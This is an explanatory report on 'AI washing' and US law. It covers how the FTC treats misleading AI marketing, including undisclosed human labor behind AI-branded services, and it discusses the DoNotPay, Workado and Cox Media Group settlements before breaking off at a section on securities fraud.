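# Misleading "artificial intelligence" marketing: legal consequences and the disclosure of human involvement

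## What AI-branded services are and how the law treats misleading advertising

An AI-branded service is one that a company sells by stating or suggesting that artificial intelligence (AI) does the work. Voice ordering at a fast-food drive-through is a typical example. A vendor tells restaurant chains that its AI takes orders with no human involved. A synthetic voice asks the driver for an order, which appears on the kitchen screen a few seconds later. Neither the driver nor the chain knows that a worker in an overseas call center listened and typed the order in.

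The driver gets the food either way and may not care who typed the order. The restaurant chain probably cares, since it expected software that costs less than staff and now depends on the vendor's ability to keep a call center running. Investors in the vendor may have the most at stake, because a company that has to hire typists can't add a thousand restaurants at little extra cost, as a software company can. These interests raise the questions of whether marketing like this should carry legal consequences and what the vendor must tell people about the workers behind the service.

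### How marketing and reality come apart

Overstating whether, or how well, a product or company uses AI goes by the name "AI washing". It covers several rather different situations.

Some products marketed as AI contain no AI. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms had sold small businesses an "AI-powered" service that supposedly targeted local ads based on conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to the complaints, the service used no voice data, and customers got email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup.

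Few cases are that clear, because there is no agreed definition of AI. In *The dangers of "AI washing"* (Axios, 2019), Frank Chen, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained about startups whose "machine learning" was really linear regression, a standard statistical method that long predates the AI boom. The article also pointed out that "AI" covers the expert systems of the 1970s, which are large sets of hand-written rules. The research firm Gartner (2017) defined AI more narrowly, as systems that change their behavior without explicit programming. A product built on hand-written rules would therefore count as AI under the broader usage but not under Gartner's definition. This makes it harder to prove that "AI-powered" is false than to prove that "no human involved" is.

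In other services, people do the work. Axios gave the example of Engineer.ai, which raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas secretly made the apps. Human labor behind an AI product is not suspicious in itself. Andrew Ng, the founder of the AI company Landing.ai, told Axios that many AI systems improve slowly and need a good deal of human help at first. He objected to companies that misrepresent how much of the work they have automated at a given moment. An arrangement in which people check, correct or complete what an automated system does is usually called "human in the loop".

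A company can easily do that without stating a false number. The automation rate, meaning the share of tasks completed with no human action, depends on whose actions the company counts. Suppose that out of 100 drive-through orders, the vendor's remote workers enter or correct 70, and restaurant employees step in on 5 others. The vendor can truthfully report that 95 orders went through without help from restaurant staff, although only 25 went through without help from anyone.

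A company can also present another firm's AI as its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, found that the restaurant-technology company Presto had done this. In such cases the AI is real and does the work, but the company misstates who built it. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts AI washing into six types, from fictitious AI to ethics pledges with nothing behind them, but does not include this one. Customers may seldom mind if the product works, but it would matter a great deal to an investor paying for proprietary technology.

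Finally, some services use real AI that performs worse than the seller claims. For example, a seller may quote an accuracy figure measured on clean recordings to customers whose recordings contain wind and traffic noise. *Keep your AI claims in check*, FTC staff guidance from February 2023, warns that a performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions. It also asks for proof of comparative claims, such as a claim that an AI product beats one without AI, and tells companies not to blame a failure on the outside developer who supplied the technology.

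### Claims of use and claims of performance

Most of these situations involve either a claim of use or a claim of performance. A claim of use is a statement that AI does the work, such as "powered by AI" or "no human involved". A claim of performance is a statement of how well the AI does it, such as "98% accurate".

Claims that a service uses AI require different evidence from claims about how well it performs. Checking whether a service uses AI means finding out what happens inside it, and in the 2023 guidance, FTC staff reminded companies that the agency employs technologists who can do this. The staff added that using an AI tool to develop a product does not put AI in the product. Performance claims can be checked by running a test or reading the company's own.

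Sellers often make both claims at once, and a false claim of use can make a true claim of performance misleading. One of Elsayed's examples is a human-in-the-loop service whose seller advertises it as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy". The 99% figure could well be correct, because people catch the errors. But a buyer who believes that no people are involved will credit the software with a skill it does not have.

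### Where the term came from

Gartner used the term "AI washing" in a press release of July 18, 2017, although some accounts credit New York University's AI Now Institute with first defining it in 2019. Gartner compared software vendors to companies that exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are, a practice known as greenwashing. It counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI companies or claimed to use AI in their products, and complained that many applied the label "a little too indiscriminately". Its concern was mostly commercial, because buyers could not tell the products apart and were putting off purchases.

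By 2019 the term "AI-washing" had become more associated with deception and money. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that startup chief executives were tempted to AI-wash because they knew it would bring funding. In 2026 the term gained a second, unrelated meaning, describing the practice of blaming layoffs on AI when the employer's real motive is to cut costs.

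### The three elements of deception

The US has no general statute on AI marketing. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without defining "deceptive". The FTC (1983) explained how it interprets the word in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress based on decades of decided cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency still relies on the statement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) that the agency proposed in July 2026 to apply the statement's test to AI companies that steer their models away from accurate answers.

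Under the 1983 statement, the FTC must show three things:

- There was a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead. The agency does not have to find anyone who was in fact misled.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled. Where a seller targets a particular group, the agency takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group.
- The representation, omission or practice was material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

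The reasonableness requirement means that sellers are not liable for unreasonable readings of their advertisements, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority of customers. This matters for a phrase like "AI-powered ordering", which one restaurant manager might take to mean that AI does everything and another that AI only helps.

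The FTC presumes that express claims are material, meaning that they matter to buyers, reasoning that a company would not pay to advertise something nobody cares about. A seller can offer evidence to rebut this presumption. The FTC may also presume that information about a product's central characteristics is material. Where no presumption applies, it may need proof, such as a survey or evidence that the product costs more than a comparable one without the advertised feature.

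According to a footnote to the statement, the FTC takes consumer preferences as given, so if buyers prefer a machine to a person, the agency need not ask whether the preference makes sense. Conversely, a real difference between two products is not material if it would not change anyone's choice. A vendor that hides human labor but gets every order right could therefore argue that its customers were buying correct orders and did not care whether a person or a machine handled them. That argument is hard to make if the vendor advertised "no human involved", and easier if it only used the word "smart".

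The FTC also committed to looking closely before it brings a case over a product that is cheap, bought often and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie. That description fits a hamburger fairly well, but not a multi-year contract for ordering software whose inner workings the buyer never sees.

### Net impression, half-truths and disclosures

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, meaning what the whole advertisement conveys to its audience, regardless of its literal wording. In a case over the painkiller Anacin, the FTC found that the advertisements conveyed that science had proved the product superior, even though they hardly used the word "established". Similarly, a website could suggest full automation with a picture of an empty order booth and a line about freeing up staff, even if every sentence on it is true.

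Omissions are harder to judge. A half-truth, which misleads by leaving out a fact needed to understand it correctly, counts as deception. So does silence where buyers will naturally assume something untrue. For example, the FTC held that a dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to list price misleads buyers by not disclosing hard prior use. But the 1983 statement explicitly says that not all omissions are deceptive, even where the missing information would benefit consumers.

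In an old case, the FTC accused a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska of leading tourists to believe that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the seller had made no claim about origin and the agency's lawyers had brought no evidence that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods. By the same reasoning, a company that sells "fast, accurate order-taking" and never mentions AI probably has no duty under deception law to say that people do the typing. Once it advertises AI, buyers may need to know about the people to understand the claim. How much a company must advertise AI before that happens is less certain, and may depend on evidence about what buyers assume.

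The FTC can require disclosure on grounds of unfairness as well as deception. Its home insulation rule requires sellers to disclose a figure for insulating ability, calculated by a set method. The agency based that general duty on unfairness because buyers had no standard measure and could not reasonably protect themselves. Buyers of AI-branded services seem to be in a similar position with automation rates, although the analogy is imperfect because insulation buyers at least knew what they wanted to measure.

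A seller can often cure a misleading impression by disclosing the missing fact, but only if the disclosure is clear and conspicuous, meaning that its audience will notice, read and understand it. The FTC assumes that many reasonable people do not read a whole advertisement, so accurate text may not correct a false headline. Stock disclaimers may not help either. Whether fine print is enough depends on what the disclosure has to do. In a case about Litton microwave ovens, the commissioners accepted fine print for a minor qualification to a survey of service technicians, but rejected it for the fact that the survey had covered only agencies authorized by Litton, because that fact undercut the headline. A footnote about "human reviewers" under the words "no human involved" would seem inadequate for the same reason.

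A seller that makes first contact through a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC's July 2026 proposal describes disclosures that companies make "repeatedly, clearly, and conspicuously", as the law firm Reed Smith puts it in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The proposal concerns AI systems that put some other objective ahead of what users ask for, but the idea that one notice may not be enough could also apply to hidden labor.

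### Substantiation and puffery

An advertiser can break the law by making an objective claim without evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true. The evidence it must have before making the claim is called substantiation. *The Prior Substantiation Doctrine*, a paper on consumer class actions, explains that the FTC has pursued unsupported claims as well as false ones since its 1972 Pfizer decision. The reasoning is that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have grounds for it.

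How much evidence is enough depends first on the advertisement. The FTC (1984) set out the rule in a policy statement on substantiation: a company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement implies no particular level of support, the company needs a "reasonable basis", which the agency works out from:

- the type of claim and the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false, and the benefits if it is true
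- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A vendor that advertises "98% accurate" on a hunch has therefore violated Section 5 on the day the advertisement runs. The vendor is still liable if a later test confirms the figure, although the FTC may decide that the case is not worth bringing, or may seek a narrower order. The requirement to have evidence beforehand matters mostly for claims about performance. A company already knows whether it employs typists, and if the charge is that a claim is false rather than unsupported, the timing of the evidence does not matter.

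The main exception is puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on. The FTC generally doesn't pursue it because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. "The future of dining" is presumably puffery. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. One seller of television antennas called its product an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take this literally. The FTC replied that, among the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to believe the antenna was better than others. "Revolutionary AI" could be puffery or a factual claim, because "AI" may describe the technology in the product even though "revolutionary" is a boast.

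### Who can act, and for whom

The FTC protects consumers, including small businesses, as the Cox Media Group case shows. State attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer protection laws, which every state has and which cover any advertisement that runs there, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that loses sales because of a competitor's false advertising can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of the subject by the unfair competition committee of INTA, an association of trademark professionals. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state law, often in class actions that follow an FTC case. If a company misleads investors, the SEC can bring civil charges and shareholders can sue for their losses. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal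 fraud charges against those who deceive investors or customers, but they have to prove intent, which the FTC does not. A single false sentence about AI could in principle expose a company to all of these actions if it appeared in both a brochure and a pitch to investors.

### What a consent order is

Much of the public record on AI marketing consists of consent orders. These are binding settlements with an agency, usually without any admission or court ruling on the law, so it is easy to read too much into them. FTC commissioners first vote that they have "reason to believe" a company has broken the law. If the company has agreed to settle, the agency publishes the complaint and proposed order, takes public comments for 30 days, and then decides whether to make the order final.

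Cox Media Group and its two partners went through these steps in 2026. The FTC announced the settlements, totaling $930,000, in May and finalized them on August 27 (FTC, 2026). It received two public comments in the interim, according to *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026). The money is to go to Cox's customers. The orders also forbid the companies to misrepresent the features of their marketing services. Section 5 already prohibited such misrepresentations, but each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, and the oversight lasts 20 years.

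An FTC rule, reprinted on the site CustomsMobile, gives the order the "same force and effect" as one that the agency wins after a trial. The rule also lets the company state that it signed only to settle and admits no violation. Nobody has tested the FTC's evidence or legal theory, and a company may well settle a case it would have won, because a trial costs more than the payment.

For that reason, a consent order doesn't settle any point of law. In 2015, the hotel company Wyndham was fighting FTC charges over its data security, and a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, agreed with it that earlier consent orders "admit no liability" and were "of little use" for working out what Section 5 specifically requires. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, reproduces the passage. The case was about unfairness rather than deception, but the reasoning seems to apply to both. A consent order over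 an AI claim is good evidence of what the FTC considers illegal, but much weaker evidence of how a judge would rule.

This limitation has grown more important. The FTC has increasingly resolved its disputes by consent order over the past 20 to 30 years, according to a paper from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that generally favors limits on regulation. As a result, companies with new kinds of products have fewer rulings from litigated cases to consult.

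### Three views of what the law should do

One view is that ordinary law against deception is enough. Misleading claims about AI are claims about a product, so the rules on net impression, half-truths and substantiation already apply to them without a legal definition of AI.

Others want a specific duty to disclose the human workers behind an AI-branded service. Under deception law, a vendor that doesn't mention them can be held liable only if someone can show what buyers assumed, and buyers who can't see how the service works may never learn that they have reason to complain.

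The remaining view is that the law should hold back because the meaning of "AI" is unsettled, early products often need human help, and the threat of penalties may silence honest companies as well as dishonest ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues more generally that regulators should weigh the harms and benefits of each restriction and limit commercial speech no more than necessary.

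## The case for ordinary law: how the FTC polices AI claims

People who think ordinary law is enough argue that a vendor that sells "fully automated" ordering but quietly employs typists has misdescribed its goods, much like a car dealer who turns back an odometer. In their view, agencies and courts already know how to deal with such sellers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, said when announcing a batch of cases in September 2024 that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Her statement, quoted in the law firm Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024), presented enforcement as a protection for honest businesses as well as for consumers.

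False AI claims hurt honest businesses, as the drive-through example shows. Suppose two vendors have the same software, which completes 25 orders in 100 without human help. One tells restaurant chains so, and the other advertises "no human involved". A chain that can't inspect either system will probably choose the second vendor. Once enough chains have been misled, they may stop believing anyone, including a third vendor whose software really does complete 95 orders in 100. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Khan's successor, similarly argued in an April 2025 FTC press release that misleading AI claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. Punishing the false claim helps the honest vendor without requiring anything of it, whereas a general disclosure rule would give both vendors paperwork.

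### The 2023 staff guidance

FTC staff explained how they would apply existing law in *Keep your AI claims in check*, which the law firm Cooley, in *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check*, dates to February 27, 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. The staff made no attempt to define AI. They called it an ambiguous term and, for their purposes, "a marketing term", and described false or unsupported claims about what a product can do as the agency's "bread and butter". They then listed four things that the FTC might ask about an advertisement:

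- Does it exaggerate what the AI product can do, perhaps beyond what any current technology can do?
- Does it promise that the product does something better than a product without AI?
- Does the seller know the reasonably foreseeable risks of the product?
- Does the product use AI at all?

Most of this guidance applies the law of deception and substantiation to AI. The question about risks is an exception because it concerns what a company found out before launch rather than what it told buyers. On that question, the staff also ruled out an excuse specific to AI, that the system is a "black box" the seller could not understand or did not know how to test. A company in that position can still sell its product, but it would be unwise to make numerical claims about it.

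Defenders of ordinary law can point out that these questions are still useful. The staff's example of an impossible claim was that software could make trustworthy predictions of human behavior. Many claims that no system could have met in early 2023 are accurate today, and a rule that requires current evidence accounts for this without being amended. A statute listing forbidden AI claims would have needed several revisions by now.

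Asking whether a product uses AI "at all" is less helpful for services with hidden workers. The drive-through vendor can truthfully answer yes, since its software handles a quarter of the orders. None of the four questions is about how much of the work people do. The question about exaggeration should cover "no human involved", which overstates what the software can do, but it is less clear that it covers "AI-powered" on its own.

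### Operation AI Comply and the money-making schemes

On September 25, 2024, Khan announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), a notice from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists the targets as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), judged that four of the five cases fit "squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition". The exception was the case against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, which the agency has since reversed.

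Supporters of relying on ordinary law see it as a strength that these cases were routine, but the reason they were routine limits what anyone can learn from them. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold ways of making money online, with AI as part of the pitch, and the claim that hurt buyers was about income. The FTC could have brought much the same complaint if the sellers had credited their results to a secret list of suppliers. The cases show that mentioning AI does not protect an old kind of fraud, but they involve little law about AI claims as such.

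The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025. The company had promised small businesses large earnings and claimed that its conversational software could replace human customer service staff. The second claim is much more relevant to this report because it could lead a business to dismiss staff it still needs.

This mixture makes the totals hard to interpret. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), Madison Fleischaker, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, counts more than a dozen FTC cases associated with AI washing in 2025 alone. That is a lot for an agency without a special statute. But the total matters less than how many of those cases concerned what the AI did and how many concerned what the buyer would earn. Three cases about the technology itself are more informative.

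### DoNotPay and the robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website promised "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time" and displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that compared the software favorably with human lawyers. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of Khan's commission, explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people.

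The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's, and had not hired any attorneys to check them, according to the agency's announcement of the final order. The FTC did not allege that it had made the comparison itself and found the chatbot worse. The complaint, in a passage reproduced by the technology site Techdirt, describes the product as a language model, some chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of them trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law.

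Framing the charge this way saved the agency a good deal of work. To test a robot lawyer fairly, someone would have to choose a representative set of legal tasks, have lawyers and the software do them, and find other lawyers to grade the results without knowing which were which. Under the substantiation rule, the company that chose to compare itself with lawyers is responsible for that test. If the test costs too much, the company can advertise something more modest, such as help with filling in forms.

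The FTC also alleged that two narrower claims were false or misleading, according to its letters to members of the public who had commented on the settlement (FTC, 2025). One was that the service could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only an email address. The other was that a general subscription included certain features that it lacked.

The final order forbids DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer or any other professional unless it has evidence to support the claim. The company also had to pay consumer redress and write to everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement and the limits of the legal features.

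The order does not stop DoNotPay from selling a mediocre legal chatbot, and Commissioner Ferguson seemed to regard this as a virtue. In the same statement, he doubted that the public would gain from aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly against a company that could "honestly advertise a system that provides something less". On this reading, ordinary law regulates how a product is described and leaves buyers to judge its quality. This works well if buyers can make use of an honest description, but people who need a lawyer and can't afford one may be poorly placed to do so.

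### Workado and the 98% detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI model had written a text. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers, some of whom paid $49 a month. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, sometimes 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

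In its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleged that the company took a free model from the website Hugging Face and did no training of its own. Two students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They called it an "academic detector" because they had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. Workado ran no tests of its own and took its accuracy figure from the students' published results on academic text.

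The figure was real, or close to it. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students, Sivesind and Winje, reported 98.2% accuracy for this model on research abstracts. They had also published other detectors trained on Wikipedia text, so a model whose training was closer to what Workado advertised was available from the same source at the same price. The claim was misleading because it applied a result for abstracts to marketing copy. FTC staff had warned in 2023 about performance claims that hold only under certain conditions, and this was a clear example.

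The tool's accuracy on ordinary text is more complicated than the publicity suggested. The FTC's press release gave its accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and Mufarrige said that it "did no better than a coin toss". If 53% were the overall accuracy, the tool would misjudge 47 out of 100 texts, half of them written by people, compared with two at the advertised accuracy.

In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of *AI-written* non-academic texts that the model recognized as AI-written. Its best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI texts outside academia was 74.5%. If both figures come from the same test and half the texts were human-written, then out of every 100 texts, the model identifies about 27 of the 50 AI texts and misses 23. To reach 74.5% accuracy overall, it must also classify about 48 of the 50 human texts correctly, wrongly flagging about two. The same arithmetic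 works for the students' results on abstracts.

| 100 texts, half human | Human texts passed | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught | AI texts missed | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts (Sivesind and Winje) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 98 |
| Non-academic text (figures in the FTC complaint) | 48 | 2 | 27 | 23 | 75 |
| Coin toss | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

On this reconstruction, nearly all of the extra errors the tool makes on unfamiliar text are AI texts that it misses. It wrongly flags human writers about as often as before. A flag is right about 27 times in 29, while an all-clear is right only about 48 times in 71. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will pass as human, but it poorly describes the risk to an honest student, whom a coin would accuse half the time. The FTC opened the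 complaint with the example of a student wrongly accused of cheating, although its own figures suggest that the tool's main fault was missing AI text.

Even so, Workado promised 98% accuracy and had evidence for 75% at best. The case also shows how easily an accuracy figure changes meaning when it is quoted without details of the test, even in a regulator's press release. Such a figure means little unless readers know what kinds of text were tested, in what proportions, and which errors it counts.

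The FTC's decision and order *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, deals with this rather well. Workado may not make any claim about how effectively its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes or repeats the claim. The order also lists the records the company must keep about its tests, including where the test data came from, how the company prevented overlap between training and test data, why the test data suits the way customers will use the product, and any confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong answers by type, like the one above. So the old rule that an advertiser must have evidence is specific enough for machine learning when someone with technical knowledge writes the order.

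Companies seem able to meet this rule. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on a large body of text of many kinds and lengths. It reports near-zero rates of false positives and false negatives for the best of them, Pangram, even on very short passages and on text run through software meant to disguise it. A company with results like these can advertise a very high accuracy figure and keep the evidence on file. Buyers who believed Workado's claim would have thought its detector, a borrowed student project, was comparably accurate.

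### Cox Media Group and the listening that never happened

Of the products in this record, Cox Media Group's supposed eavesdropping service, "Active Listening", comes closest to having no AI in it. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, quotes the sales material at length. Cox wrote on its website, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI". Salespeople asked customers "Where do you want us to listen?" and told doubters that the data came from 570 sources, giving Amazon's Alexa and Samsung as examples. They also said that up to half of the behavior the system analyzed was related to voice.

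The FTC alleged that the resold email lists customers got instead were not even targeted by location. A business that paid to reach people within ten miles of Orlando got names from across the country, only a fraction of them nearby. Cox had also assured customers that people had opted in to being listened to, by which it meant that they had accepted their apps' terms of service.

Unusually, Cox would have had no defense even if its claim had been true. The FTC noted that collecting people's voice data on such thin consent would itself have broken the law, so Cox might have been in more trouble if it had actually carried out the surveillance.

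Cox replied that it had trusted its supplier. In a statement that appears in The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), it said that its local staff had worked from the supplier's sales material, and that it had since withdrawn that material and stopped using the product. This defense helps little under Section 5, because the FTC need not prove that a seller knew its claim was false. The FTC also filed a complaint against the supplier, *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, alleging that MindSift, which sold the service for Cox to offer under the Cox brand, had written the sales language and ghost-written Cox's answers to skeptical customers. It therefore charged MindSift both with deceiving its own customers and with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. A third firm, 1010 Digital Works, faced the same two charges.

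The Cox cases are a useful practical guide for AI-branded services, though not a legal precedent. Many companies that sell "their" AI are reselling someone else's and may not know who or what does the work. The cases suggest that the FTC will hold resellers to what they tell buyers and suppliers to what they tell resellers, so neither can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

The FTC stated in passing that Cox did not use AI to detect conversations, but the count against the company, which the agency would have had to prove, does not mention AI. It lists three misrepresentations: that the service used voice data, that people had consented to this, and that the lists were local. The FTC's proposed order, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, also leaves AI out of the things that Cox may not misrepresent, which are the features of its marketing services, voice data, consent and geographic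 targeting. Similarly, in the Workado complaint, the FTC described the false statement about blog posts and Wikipedia but charged only the accuracy claim.

Supporters of ordinary law can take this as good evidence for their view. The FTC dealt with a bogus AI product without having to define AI, because a seller who invents a technology nearly always invents some checkable facts too. But the two cases don't show whether this approach would work against a vendor that advertises only "AI-powered ordering", with no number, no described mechanism and no mention of staff. Such a vendor offers few facts to check, and the FTC did not rest its charge on the AI label alone in either case.

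### What the FTC refused to add

The FTC had to say how far it thought ordinary law should go when it received public comments on the DoNotPay and Workado settlements. Two advocacy groups, EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supported both orders and asked the agency to go further.

In the DoNotPay case, EPIC wanted clear disclaimers about errors in the legal advice and a detailed explanation of how the AI works. The Center wanted audits before the company released a system and throughout the system's use. The FTC declined all these requests in January 2025. It reasoned that DoNotPay must have reliable evidence before it makes a claim, and that this requirement addressed the company's statements about its AI without "specifically mandating testing and auditing".

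Seven months later, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC answered comments on Workado in nearly the same way. EPIC asked for independent tests and for a finding that Workado's conduct was unfair as well as deceptive. The Center asked that Workado publish each detector's effectiveness on its website and tell customers they could cancel. The FTC agreed that substantiation matters and can include independent testing, but concluded that a ban on unsupported claims already covered Workado's conduct.

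These refusals are the clearest official statement of the ordinary-law view. The FTC corrects what a company says and is satisfied if the company then says nothing. As a result, Workado's customers were told fairly little. The order required an email telling them that the FTC had found no proof behind the 98% claim and that the company had stopped making it. The prescribed text also included a hope that they would use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing", but it did not give them the 74.5% or 53.2% figures. A customer who wanted to know how well the detector worked on marketing copy would have learned more from the complaint.

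The agency's refusals can be defended. It had to fit the order to the violation, and a mandatory accuracy figure could also mislead buyers, as the press release showed. Still, the refusals count against any claim that the existing approach, which removes false information, also gives buyers the information they lack.

### From Khan to Ferguson

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The FTC kept pursuing cases over AI marketing under the new leadership, as Ferguson's earlier vote on DoNotPay had suggested it might. In his 2024 statement, Ferguson was "happy to vote" for the complaint and told businesses that exploit AI hype to expect "a knock on the door". He wrote separately to make clear that holding AI companies to the standards of honesty that apply to every industry was different from regulating "AI qua AI", which Congress had not given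 the FTC the power to do.

Khan's "no AI exemption" and Ferguson's "same standards" amount to almost the same rule, but Khan was warning companies that AI's novelty would not excuse them, while Ferguson was warning the agency's admirers that it gave the FTC no extra authority. In April 2026 Ferguson told a Senate committee that the FTC encourages growth in AI by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception" (quoted in Fleischaker). The FTC now presented enforcement as a way to promote AI, and companies still needed evidence for their claims.

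The cases are limited evidence of continuity. The FTC's file numbers appear to begin with the fiscal year in which staff opened a matter. If so, staff opened the Workado investigation in fiscal 2023 and the Cox investigation in fiscal 2024, both under Khan. Ferguson's commission chose to finish these cases, but finishing a case is weaker evidence of priorities than starting one. The unanimous votes also mean less than they seem to, because fewer commissioners voted each time. Five commissioners from both parties approved the DoNotPay order, three voted for the Workado settlement, and the 2-0 vote on Cox came from a commission with only two Republicans left on it.

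Fleischaker sees two shifts of emphasis in the recent cases. Many concern claims made to other businesses rather than to consumers, and the FTC has revived the "means and instrumentalities" charge against suppliers. The revival is a little surprising, since Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the agency used that charge against Rytr. But the two uses are quite different, because MindSift allegedly wrote the lies that Cox told, while Rytr made a general writing tool that some users might abuse.

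The agency's attention may also be moving elsewhere. In its July 2026 proposal on steered AI answers, the FTC warned companies against altering their models' output to comply with state laws such as Colorado's (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). At the end of September 2026, the conservative news site Townhall reported that the agency had begun investigating leading AI companies (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*). An investigation does not mean the FTC has accused the companies of wrongdoing, and the concerns Townhall mentioned, accountability and consumer safety, are broader than marketing.

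### The objection that nearly everyone settled

DoNotPay, Workado, Cox and Cox's partners all settled, so critics of the ordinary-law view can fairly ask how anyone knows the law covers AI claims if nobody has made the FTC prove it.

The settlement documents confirm their formal point. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Workado, the company gave up any right to have the decision state findings of fact and conclusions of law, and any right to challenge it in court. The decision has a "Findings" section, but its two findings only give Workado's name and address and state that the FTC has jurisdiction. The Cox order is the same in this respect, except that if the FTC has to sue to collect the money, the court must take the facts in the complaint as true.

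Defenders can reasonably reply that only the product was new. Other advertisers had fought over the doctrines in these cases for decades, in disputes about painkillers and ovens. A company with a test showing 98% accuracy on marketing copy would presumably have produced it, since that would have ended the case. Cox presumably had no voice data to produce. Companies do settle cases they could win, but it is hard to see how these companies could have won.

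That answer is persuasive for claims that include a number or describe a mechanism. It is weaker for some questions that matter to AI-branded services and that these settlements leave open. A judge might regard "robot lawyer" as a joke rather than a promise to match a human lawyer. A large restaurant chain with its own engineers might have to show more diligence than a small business buying local ads before its misunderstanding counts as reasonable. The settlements also don't resolve whether a company that advertises AI and stays silent about its workers has told a half-truth, because none of these cases depended on hidden workers.

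Enforcement is also slow, and a trial would make it slower. Workado advertised its accuracy figure from about November 2022 until June 2024. The FTC announced the settlement in April 2025 and made it final that August, more than a year after the advertising ended. Cox stopped making its claims in mid-2024, and its order became final in August 2026. Case-by-case enforcement comes after the buyer has made the purchase, sometimes long after, and protects later buyers mainly if other sellers take notice.

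Enforcement also depends on someone becoming suspicious. Workado's model and its test results were on a public website, where anyone could compare them with the advertisement. Cox boasted on its own homepage of eavesdropping, and some of its customers doubted the story from the start. Once FTC investigators have a reason to, they can demand documents and look inside a product, which gives them an advantage over private buyers. But they have much less reason to investigate a vendor whose typists work unseen in an overseas call center and whose orders come out right.

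## Ordinary law applied to investors: securities fraud and criminal charges

Investors have more reason than customers to ask who does the work, because that determines how cheaply the company can grow. They tend to ask by email, and founders reply the same way, which leaves a record. A dispute over fundraising can therefore reveal hidden labor that the FTC would struggle to notice.

A vendor's founder who repeats "no human involved" in a pitch to investors may be committing securities fraud, even if the company has never listed its shares on an exchange. As in consumer law, the statement must be false or a half-truth, and it must be material, here to a reasonable investor. The main difference is that the speaker's state of mind matters.

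### Negligence, recklessness and intent
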